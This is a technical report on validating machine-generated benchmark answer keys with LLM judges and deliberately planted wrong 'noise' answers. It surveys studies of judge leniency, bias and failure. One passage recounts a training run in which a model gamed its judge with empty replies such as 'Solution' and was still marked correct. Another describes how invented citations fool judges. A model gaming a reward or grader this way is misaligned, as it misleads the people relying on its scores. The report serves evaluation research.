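# Checking generated benchmark answers with an LLM judge and planted noise answers

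## Why a generated answer needs checking

A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key, and a language model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. People used to write both the questions and the key, but now a language model or a program often does. This makes new questions easy to produce, but nobody has confirmed the answers. Builders can ask another language model, the judge, whether each answer is correct. Because a judge may approve every answer, some builders plant deliberately wrong ones, known as noise answers, among the answers it checks, and trust its approval only if it also rejects the planted ones.

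In this report, an item is one question together with its answer. The proposed answer is the one the generating pipeline attached to the question, and it may be wrong.

### Why builders generate questions

Old questions leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet tuned as assistants. Given a few solved examples and one new question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, in this way, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 0.8%. Marking every leaked item wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four. That penalty is harsh, since the model could presumably have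 solved some of those items without having seen them, but its original score clearly meant less than it seemed to.

Benchmark scores also reach a ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. Their saturation index is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. By this index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks show high or very high saturation. That count is probably too high, because their default standard error treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

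Fresh questions help with both problems, but writing them by hand is slow. A professional mathematician can spend days on one competition problem. Generating questions by machine costs far less. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt seven subject areas of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test, for under $15. In a separate check of questions that various models had generated from recent documents, human annotators found about 15% invalid, meaning unclear, not sensible or not answerable from the source document.

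### What a wrong answer does to a score

If 8 of 100 answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 92, and a model that happens to make the same mistakes as the key scores higher. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* that if a share K of the items is faulty, and two models score equally on the faulty ones, the measured gap between them is (1 − K) times the true gap. The models stay in the same order, so they conclude that some noise does little harm to a ranking as long as it is unbiased. This depends on the models scoring equally on the faulty items, but a model that shares the generator's habits may well match more of its wrong answers than an unrelated model would. *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine images and text, cites earlier work by Northcutt and colleagues in which an average label-error rate of 3.3%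 was enough to change model rankings.

Errors in a benchmark can change scores by a large amount. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written problems in condensed matter theory. The physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure. Some repairs added a missing assumption to the question instead of changing the answer, so wrong answer keys do not account for the whole rise. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, reports gains of 30 to 40 points on items whose problem or answer had been wrong.

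A wrong key also makes an item look hard, because every capable model "fails" it, and that is the result a builder looking for difficult questions wants. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this on ImageNet, an image-recognition test whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice, so the errors are known. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong, the figure is 61%. The exact numbers may not carry over to maths questions, but the mechanism does not depend on images, because discarding whatever models get right removes items with correct keys much faster than items with wrong ones.

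Audits of other benchmarks have also found defective items. In *MMGist*, all 12 models failed the same 695 of 23,250 items, and a manual check found 27.8% of those defective. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of coding tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions.

Such errors also tend to persist. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes labels that stay unchanged after release while later benchmarks copy them, including the mistakes. MMLU dates from 2021, and a December 2026 study still found wrong answer keys in it, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). In 61 of the resolved cases, the answer the tested models shared was correct.

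### From a seed problem to an answer program

*VeRA*, from ByteDance's Seed group and Princeton, is the best-documented attempt to generate benchmark items and screen their answers with planted errors. Cheng, Liu and colleagues published it in February 2026 and revised it heavily in November. The method starts from a seed, which is an existing problem with a known answer. In the paper's simplest example, Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, and the problem is to find how many she has left.

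A language model (GPT-5 in the paper's runs) turns the seed into a template, a generator and an answer program. The template is the question with gaps in it, for instance "[name] starts with [a] apples and hands [b] to [friend]; how many are left?" The generator is code that fills the gaps, here drawing a and b so that b is no larger than a. The answer program checks whether the chosen values are allowed and computes the answer, here a − b. The first version of the paper calls the answer program the verifier.

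The generator draws a set of values θ, the template T prints the question x = T(θ), and the answer program V returns (valid, y) = V(θ). If the values are valid, x and y form a new item, with y as its proposed answer. Packages for all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100 to produce. Each further item takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't need a language model to write anything.

If the answer program is correct, every item drawn from it has a correct answer, but an error in the program affects the whole family of items.

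### What running the code cannot show

Some faults are easy to find. VeRA discards a package whose code does not compile, crashes on sample values, or rarely finds values that pass its own check. A language model also checks the finished question for contradictions and ambiguity. But code can pass all these checks and still compute the answer to a different question from the one written.

In a harder apples problem, Alice starts with 12 apples, gives 4 to Bob and eats a quarter of the rest. How many did she eat? The answer is 2, but a program that computes how many she has left returns 6. The program runs without error, accepts only sensible inputs and returns 6 every time, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. Cheng and colleagues name three such errors: solving for the wrong quantity, as here, ignoring a condition stated in the question, and making an algebraic mistake.

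Some variants can be checked against the seed. VeRA's "equivalent" or E variants keep the seed's reasoning and change only numbers, names, wording or language, so the answer program must return the seed's known answer when it receives the seed's own numbers. In the apples example, V(5, 2) must return 3. This check is called seed anchoring, and a package that fails it goes back for another attempt. On Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 harder maths problems, 63 seeds produced an acceptable package on the first try and 89 did within twenty tries.

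A program can match one known answer and still be wrong. For example, a program that returned b + 1 would also give 3 for Alice's apples, but it would give 4 instead of 6 when she starts with 9 and gives away 3. Such coincidences seem to be rare, since experts later checked 209 generated E variants and found no errors.

"Hardened" or H variants change the problem, so the known answer is of little use for checking them. One of VeRA's seeds comes from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In it, triangle ABC has a circumscribed circle with radius R = 13 and centre O, and an inscribed circle with radius r = 6 and centre I. The lines IA and OI are perpendicular, and the question asks for AB · AC, which is 468. An E variant with R = 14 and r = 5 keeps the right angle and has the answer 420. The H variant replaces the right angle with an arbitrary angle, so it needs a new answer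 program. The seed is still the special case of 90°, but matching its answer would not show whether the program handles other angles correctly.

The same example shows how a small ambiguity can create a mismatch between the question and the program. For R = 15, r = 5 and an angle of 60° between IA and OI, the February version gives 600. This is correct if 60° is the angle at I inside the triangle AIO. A reader who takes "OI" as the direction from O to I gets 120° for that angle, and the answer becomes 375. Unless the question states which convention the program uses, a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

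### The judge and its two kinds of error

VeRA has no known answer for an H variant, so it uses a judge to check the proposed one. Other projects do the same for both generated and collected questions. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes showing a model each question with its official answer and dropping the question if the model called the answer invalid. The project also kept questions that a weak model never solved. A question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter, because a correct solution wouldn't match the answer, so the project relied heavily on the judge to catch such errors.

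In each trial, the judge gets a question with one answer and either accepts or rejects that answer. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A false acceptance keeps an item whose proposed answer is wrong, and a false rejection discards an item whose proposed answer is right. A false rejection wastes a good item, but the generator can usually supply another, whereas a false acceptance puts a wrong answer key into the benchmark.

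Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this difference. For example, two judges might each give one verdict per item on 100 generated items, 92 with right answers and 8 with wrong ones. The first judge approves every item, while the second rejects some.

| | Approves everything | Choosier judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 92 | 83 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 0 | 9 |
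| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 89% |
| TPR | 100% | 90% |
| TNR | 0% | 75% |
| Wrong answers among the items kept | 8 of 100 | 2 of 85 |

The first judge has the better accuracy but is useless, because it catches no wrong answers and leaves their share of the benchmark at 8%. The second discards nine good items but reduces that share to 2.4%.

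A judge's accuracy depends on the base rate π, the share of proposed answers that were right to begin with: accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR, where TPR is the share of right answers the judge accepts and TNR is the share of wrong answers it rejects. When π is 0.92, the judge's handling of wrong answers contributes at most 8 points out of 100. A better generator raises π and shrinks that contribution further. At π = 0.99, a judge that approves every answer is 99% accurate.

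Real figures look much the same. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 of their generated multiple-choice items by hand and found six faulty, three with a wrong label and three with no correct option. Their judge flagged five items, three of them faulty. Its TPR was therefore about 97% and its TNR 50%, though the TNR is based on only six items. Its accuracy was 93.8%. Approving all 80 items would have scored 92.5%, a difference of one item, even though the judge caught half the faulty ones.

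Yuan and colleagues could work this out only because people had already checked the items by hand, which is the labour a judge is meant to save. Without such a check, a builder does not know which proposed answers are wrong, so cannot count how many of them the judge accepted. Checking 80 items by hand also yielded only six faults to learn from. Planted answers avoid both problems because the builder knows they are wrong and can make as many as the test needs. VeRA shows its judge three planted answers for every two showings of the proposed answer.

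## How judges come to accept wrong answers

Planting wrong answers makes sense only if judges tend to approve the answers they are shown. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 14 language models, using human labels to identify mistaken approvals.

### Fourteen judges and 366 buggy programs

High-school students had written 366 faulty Python programs for 69 assignments. The 14 models wrote comments to help the students fix the programs, then judged their own and one another's comments. For six of the models, people labelled every comment as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that was not in the program. Labelling the comments from five of the six models took about 200 hours. Of roughly 6,000 labelled comments, 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid.

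Most judges had a true positive rate above 96%, so they accepted nearly every valid comment. Their true negative rates were mostly below 25%, so they also accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid ones. All 14 judges agreed in rejecting 2% of the invalid comments and in accepting more than a quarter of them. Because their mistakes overlapped heavily, a majority vote did not help, and its true negative rate was 19.2%. Jain and colleagues then tried letting a minority of judges veto a comment and correcting the totals statistically.

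A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% does little to improve a set of answers. Given 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, it accepts 888 valid and 56 invalid ones, so the invalid share falls only from 7.5% to 6%. It rejects 19 invalid comments but also 37 valid ones. Its accuracy is 90.7%, slightly lower than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest TNR of the 14 (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). On the same 1,000 comments, it would catch 40 of the 75 invalid ones and discard 150 valid ones. It may be the better judge for a benchmark builder who can generate more items cheaply, though 4.3% of the remaining comments would still be invalid.

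These numbers come from a single, fairly subjective task. A comment can diagnose the bug correctly but suggest a bad fix, and the labelling rules counted harmless but redundant remarks as valid. A maths answer leaves much less room for opinion. The prompt also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged approval despite a warning that they might be invalid. Jain and colleagues leave other domains to future work. The judge that Yuan and colleagues used on multiple-choice items also tended towards approval, though only six of those items were faulty.

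### Failing to tell, and approving when in doubt

A low TNR can have two sources. The judge may be unable to tell right from wrong, and it may say "correct" whenever it is unable to tell. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, proposed a simple model that separates them. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict with probability c, and in all other cases says "correct" with probability p, its leniency. Then:

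TPR = c + (1 − c) × p

TNR = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

A judge with p = 0.5 favors neither verdict. Thakur and colleagues estimated c and p from judges' verdicts on answers to 400 trivia questions, with the reference answers shown to each judge. The last two columns below are calculated from the formulas.

| Judge | c | p | Implied TPR | Implied TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
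| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 100% | 66% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% |

Nobody would use these models as judges today, but the decomposition applies to any judge whose TPR and TNR are known, because adding the two formulas gives c = TPR + TNR − 1. For a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, as in the programming study, c is 0.21 and p is 0.95. Such a judge can tell right from wrong in about a fifth of cases and approves nearly all the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a c of 0.37 and a p of 0.74, was better at telling comments apart and less lenient. Removing its remaining leniency would not have made it a good judge, because a neutral judge with the same c would have a TNR of only about 69%.

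Some wrong answers are clearly harder to catch than others, though the model treats them all as equally hard. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. One vague answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. A judge therefore has a separate true negative rate (TNR) for each kind of wrong answer.

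Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, from judgment biases, where its verdict shifts with something irrelevant, such as length or tone. A more capable judge should make fewer judgment errors, but it may keep its biases.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that cannot solve a problem has little to check a proposed answer against. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then judged the responses. Each judge had also answered the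 questions itself, so the team could compare its verdicts on questions it had got right with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong.

They report agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
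| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Giving them an expert's reference answer recovered most of the lost accuracy, so they could compare two answers well enough and mainly lacked a correct one to compare with. For Yi, the gap between the first two columns is within the margin of error. The small Qwen model with a human reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

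On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference did not help it judge responses. Its agreement with the experts was 0.13 with that reference and 0.16 with none. A wrong reference could be worse than none, because judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with it. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

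Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both lower kappa, so a low value shows that a judge is unreliable but not that it accepts too much. Krumdick and colleagues also counted false acceptances and found that, on average, judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves. A model that makes a mistake while answering will often repeat it while judging, and so accept the wrong answer.

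Builders of generated benchmarks want questions that strong models fail, but a judge is least reliable on those questions. A hardened variant of the kind VeRA produces also has no known answer to use as a reference. If related models write the answer program and judge its output, they may both misread the question in the same way.

The judges in this study date from 2024, and a newer model can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not. The questions a newer judge cannot answer are therefore harder, but a benchmark meant to challenge the newest models also uses harder questions.

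### A remembered answer against a supplied one

Giving the judge a reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be another person's name or "Paris". The judge's task was to grade against the supplied reference, so when the reference is "Paris", it should accept "Paris" and reject "Buffon".

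Replacing the reference answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by 27 to 52 points, depending on the dataset and the type of replacement. In several settings, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The judge was evidently relying on its own knowledge instead of the reference. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. Losses were larger when the replacement was a famous name rather than an obscure one, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts.

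Models trained to reason before answering lost far fewer points. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13 to 54 points, while its reasoning version lost 2 to 27. GPT-5 lost 0.4 to 12. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss in seven of eight settings.

The largest losses came when the response matched the false reference and the judge rejected it anyway. Under the task's rules, this is a false rejection, so a judge's reliance on its own knowledge does not always push it towards approval. It is also debatable whether this reliance is a fault in a judge that checks generated answers, since such a judge usually has no reference and the builder wants it to use what it knows. The danger is that its knowledge may be wrong or belong to a slightly different question. This could happen with a variant of a famous competition problem if the judge remembers the answer to the original,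 but Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, so this remains a guess.

### Answers with no content

Some judges approve responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. The run used a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, to reward a model by comparing each of its responses with a reference answer. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

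Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the response. None of the ten responses answers a question, so every approval is a false acceptance. Averaged over five sets of questions, the false acceptance rate was 81% for LLaMA3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 and 6% for GPT-o1. Rates could vary widely between question sets. Claude 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, but to none of the questions in another set.

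Qwen2.5-72B accepted a colon as a correct answer, even though it had agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses, with a kappa of 0.88. Its larger size did not prevent this error. The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model accepted only 13% of the empty responses.

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it grades the reference answer instead of the response. Thakur and colleagues suspected that this happens with unrelated replies, after seeing some judges accept "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. A later result from Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate on grade-school maths fell from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

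Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-acceptance rate from 51% to 5% on one set but raised it from 88% to 96% on another. Training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two judges with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labeled "wrong". The new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses and judged ordinary ones about as well as before.

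An answer program normally returns a number or an expression, so benchmark builders will rarely see this exact failure. It matters more for measuring judges, because a judge's TNR on plausible wrong answers is weak evidence of its TNR on strange ones, and the reverse is presumably also true.

### Judges that reject too much

Language models do not have a fixed tendency to approve. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the tendency, well known from human surveys, to agree with whatever a question suggests. The models were given nine tasks on legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", while another version asked a yes-or-no question about whether the clause was valid.

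In English, all five models gave more negative verdicts in the yes/no version than in the neutral version, with increases of 31% to 203%. GPT-4o gave 1,265 negative verdicts out of 3,394 in the neutral version and 2,145 in the yes/no version. The wording also changed the results in German and Polish, but in no consistent direction.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" itself, whatever it means. The evidence is a third version, which asked whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant agreement. Four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the negative option in the neutral version. That comparison is questionable because "no" now stands for the positive option. All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the positive option in the neutral version, and for GPT-4o the count fell from 2,129 to 1,476. The counts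 fit a simpler explanation, that all these yes/no wordings make models less likely to affirm a claim. The neutral version also always listed the positive option first, which may have inflated that option's count.

On either reading, asking "Is this answer correct?" can make a judge more likely to reject an answer. Whether that helps depends on the model. With the yes/no wording, GPT-4o's correct rejections rose by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%. Gemma 2's correct rejections about doubled, but its wrong rejections more than quadrupled. These models answered in a single word, whereas the judges in the programming study wrote an analysis first and then chose between "valid" and "invalid". That could explain part of why the results differ, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

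Strict instructions can also make judges too cautious. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers and let them declare a tie. When the two answers were identical, two Qwen models declared a tie on all 102 pairs, under both a neutral and a strict prompt. When one answer was better, the strict prompt made them pick it less often, with the success rate falling from 82% to 59% for one model and from 87% to 79% for the other. In a smaller experiment with one of these models, the extra misses under the strict prompt were ties rather than choices of the worse answer. A prompt that makes a judge cautious may therefore help it reject wrong answers but also make it miss right ones.

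Some of the studies that found lenient judges also found overly strict ones. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 92.8% of the comments by one model, Qwen Coder Plus, were valid. The judges' estimates of that share ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the judge furthest from the truth was too strict. Among the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, JudgeLM-7B clearly tended to reject answers, and the best judges made more false rejections than false acceptances. This last result is consistent with their leniency, because if most answers are right, even a lenient judge has many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

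### Judges of 2026

Most of the figures so far describe models from 2024 and 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. Because a judge's verdict may also change when the same prompt is repeated, they subtracted the changes that occurred with repetition alone.

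Position bias, the best-known flaw of language-model judges, has almost disappeared in newer judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6% for the newer ones. Sensitivity to emotional tone and invented citations has not weakened. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalised it, even when the padded answer was better.

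Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, judges that return a probability for each option and write no text. At the median, the newer language models cost 37 times as much per judgment. The order of the answers affected the judgments of all eight decision models. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

In that test, both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the "better" one was only clearer. A judge that switched to the other answer changed its assessment of the writing without accepting anything false, so these results are only weak evidence about wrong answer keys.

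Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, test more directly whether judges accept wrong answers, because one answer in each of their pairs was wrong. They added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 21% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 29% and Gemma 4 26B in 49%. They do not report results for the same pairs without the citations, so some of these errors may have other causes. But adding a warning about false authority to the prompt reduced the rates to 9%, 17% and 25%, which suggests that the citations caused many of the errors. Confident phrasing had little effect on Opus 4.6, which still chose the right answer 99% of the time.

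Asking Opus 4.6 to review its own verdicts for bias corrected 28 of 106 mistakes involving citations, while the warning corrected 62. The review typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still found nothing wrong with the verdict.

The newer judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues penalised invented citations, so the two studies seem to disagree. But they used different models and different material. Lukassen and colleagues attached their invented references, some of which looked implausible, to ordinary answers, while Yin and colleagues made theirs part of a false claim written in scholarly language. A builder cannot assume that a current judge will react as the judges did in either study.

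None of these 2026 comparisons reports a true positive rate or true negative rate for single answers. Choosing between two answers is easier, because the judge only has to notice which one is worse. The same judge may still accept the worse answer when it sees that answer alone. The newest model with single-answer verdicts in these studies is GPT-5. It graded well when given a reference answer, but a newly generated question doesn't have one.

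## Making noise answers that test the judge

A judge without a reference answer has to determine for itself whether an answer is right. Noise answers can test this only if they are wrong and hard to reject by a shortcut. If a noise answer is actually right, a good judge is penalized for accepting it, and if a shortcut is enough to reject it, a judge can pass without solving the problem. These two conditions conflict because the mistakes that are hardest to spot are often the hardest to confirm.

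### Changing a number by rule

The easiest method is to change the proposed answer. In the February version of VeRA, Cheng and colleagues shift an integer up or down by 1 and a real number up or down by 10%. An answer of 468 yields 467 and 469, and an answer of 2.5 yields 2.25 and 2.75. Each noise answer differs from the proposed one, so it is wrong whenever the proposed answer is right, but it could be right if the proposed answer is wrong.

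The best argument for small shifts is that a rough estimate cannot separate 468 from 469, so a judge that accepts one and rejects the other has probably calculated the answer. A judge that cannot solve the problem will tend to approve both or reject both. VeRA discards the item in either case. Its check, called noise discrimination, runs two trials with the proposed answer and three with noise answers, and keeps the item only if the judge gives the expected verdict (accepting the proposed answer or rejecting a noise answer) in at least four of the five.

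A shift of exactly 1 gives only two different noise answers, and VeRA needs three. The example code in the February version shifts the answer up or down by a whole number from 1 to 9, with equal chance, and never goes below zero. For real numbers, the largest shift is 10% of the answer or 1.0, whichever is greater.

### Mistakes that a model really made

A judge is usually more likely to accept a wrong answer that a model reached by reasoning than one made by shifting a number. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected wrong answers that GPT-4o had reached by reasoning. They took hard questions with existing answer keys, in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and sampled several responses to each. They dropped questions where the responses were all right or all wrong, and built 350 pairs from the rest, each with one right and one wrong response.

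For example, a model asked how many ordered pairs of positive whole numbers multiply to 360 might answer 24 on some tries and 12 on others, when it counts (4, 90) and (90, 4) as the same pair. The response ending in 12 would become the wrong one in a pair of responses.

Tan and colleagues deliberately took both responses from the same model. If the responses came from different models, a weak model's mistakes might be too obvious, and a judge could choose by writing style or favour its own responses. They also reasoned that a model that solves a question only some of the time will struggle to tell its right responses from its wrong ones.

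The results, from 2024 and early 2025, support this. GPT-4o did better than chance but was still unreliable. It picked the right response in 56.6% of the pairs, even with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 80.9% at its highest effort setting. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted, so random guessing would score about 25%.

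Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% when judging pairs built from GPT-4o's responses, but only 44.8% on 270 pairs built from its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so Claude's pairs were somewhat harder in general, but Claude's score fell much more. Each model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. GPT-4o scored 56.6% at judging and 54.6% at solving, while Claude scored 64.3% and 64.6%. The match was looser within subjects, as GPT-4o was better at judging maths than solving it, but better at solving coding questions than judging them.

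A builder can be certain these responses are wrong only because there is an answer key, and a hardened VeRA variant has no key. The builder can still sample responses from a model and keep those that disagree with the proposed answer, but the proposed answer may be the wrong one.

### Damage done on purpose

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the flaw before a model writes anything. They generate pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about a document, such as a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has one flaw in one turn. In one of the seven flaw types, the user asks something the document does not cover and the assistant invents an answer. In the better conversation, the user also asks an unanswerable question, but the assistant admits the document does not say.

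Tang and colleagues generate the good and flawed conversations separately, with matching topics and situations. Writing a good conversation and then spoiling one turn would be simpler, but a judge could compare the two versions and look only at the difference. The flawed turn must match the other turns in tone and length, and may not contain phrases that point out the flaw.

A model told to include one flaw may leave it out or add others. GPT-5.5 therefore checks the plan, then whether the conversations follow it, and finally whether the document supports every claim outside the flawed turn. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The checker is told which flaw to look for and where, so its task is easier than the judge's. It can still make mistakes, and people who examined a sample found some faulty labels.

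GPT-5.5, which also wrote the conversations, ranked second among 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. Tan and colleagues found the opposite effect, with Claude doing much worse on its own responses. This is probably because they collected mistakes the model had failed to notice, whereas Tang and colleagues told a model to insert a flaw, and a model may recognise its own idea of a flaw. A judge that writes its own noise answers may therefore look better than it is.

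In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) vary the amount of damage. They start with good summaries, stories, answers and translations, then damage the letters, words or sentences in them. For example, code deletes random characters or reorders sentences, while a language model replaces names with fictional ones or adds grammatical errors. Where the texts are long enough, each method has a minor and a major version.

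A judge scores the original and the damaged text separately. Wang and colleagues then use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores, to see whether the originals score higher. They convert the p-value into a discernment score, D = log₀.₀₅(p). A D of 1 means p = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a D of 2 means p = 0.0025. They report the average D over all kinds of damage and the minimum, which is the D for the kind the judge notices least.

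Comparing the scores of each text and its damaged version accounts for some judges scoring more generously than others. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo both detected the change in summaries damaged with fictional names. Llama 3's scores fell from high for the originals to moderate for the damaged versions, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from moderate to much lower.

This kind of damage makes a text worse but not necessarily false. A summary with typing errors can still be accurate, and swapping two sentences may do no harm. The test also works on groups of texts, but a benchmark builder needs a verdict on each item. With a large enough group, a judge can get a high D while missing many of the damaged texts.

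Noise answers of graded difficulty can show where the judge starts to fail. For a proposed answer of 468, a builder could plant 4,680, 500 and 469. Distance from the proposed answer is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. If the usual mistake in a problem is to count everything twice, the judge may be more likely to accept 936 than 469.

### When the noise itself is broken

Wrong answers written by a model can be damaged without anyone noticing. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes how this happened in his own study of judges. For each of 500 Turkish Wikipedia passages, DeepSeek wrote one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. A judge then had to pick the faithful answer. GLM-5.2 did so in 64% of cases, compared with 96% on an existing English test, which looked like a 32-point drop in Turkish.

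The usual checks made the result more convincing. The gap had already appeared with 50 passages. When Gemini instead of DeepSeek wrote the Turkish answers, GLM-5.2 scored 100%, so Ballı concluded that this judge had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

The cause was a five-token output limit in Ballı's code, which he had applied to DeepSeek's answers as well as to the judges' one-letter verdicts, but not to Gemini's answers. As a result, 81% of DeepSeek's "wrong" answers were conversational openings, such as "Of course", that broke off after a few words. Another 12.2% were identical to the right answer, so no judge could have told them apart. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments. Ballı discovered this only when he read twenty of the raw items. After he raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out such openings, 98.8% of the wrong answers were usable and GLM-5.2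 scored 100%.

Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for a mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. Ballı argues that wrong answers written by a model lack one, but that a program can check wrong answers made by rule from a known answer by comparing the two strings. To show this, he had a program change the first number in 30 of 50 Turkish sentences and deliberately skip the other 20, chosen at random. A string comparison flagged all 20 skipped sentences and none of the other 30, without a model or a human reader.

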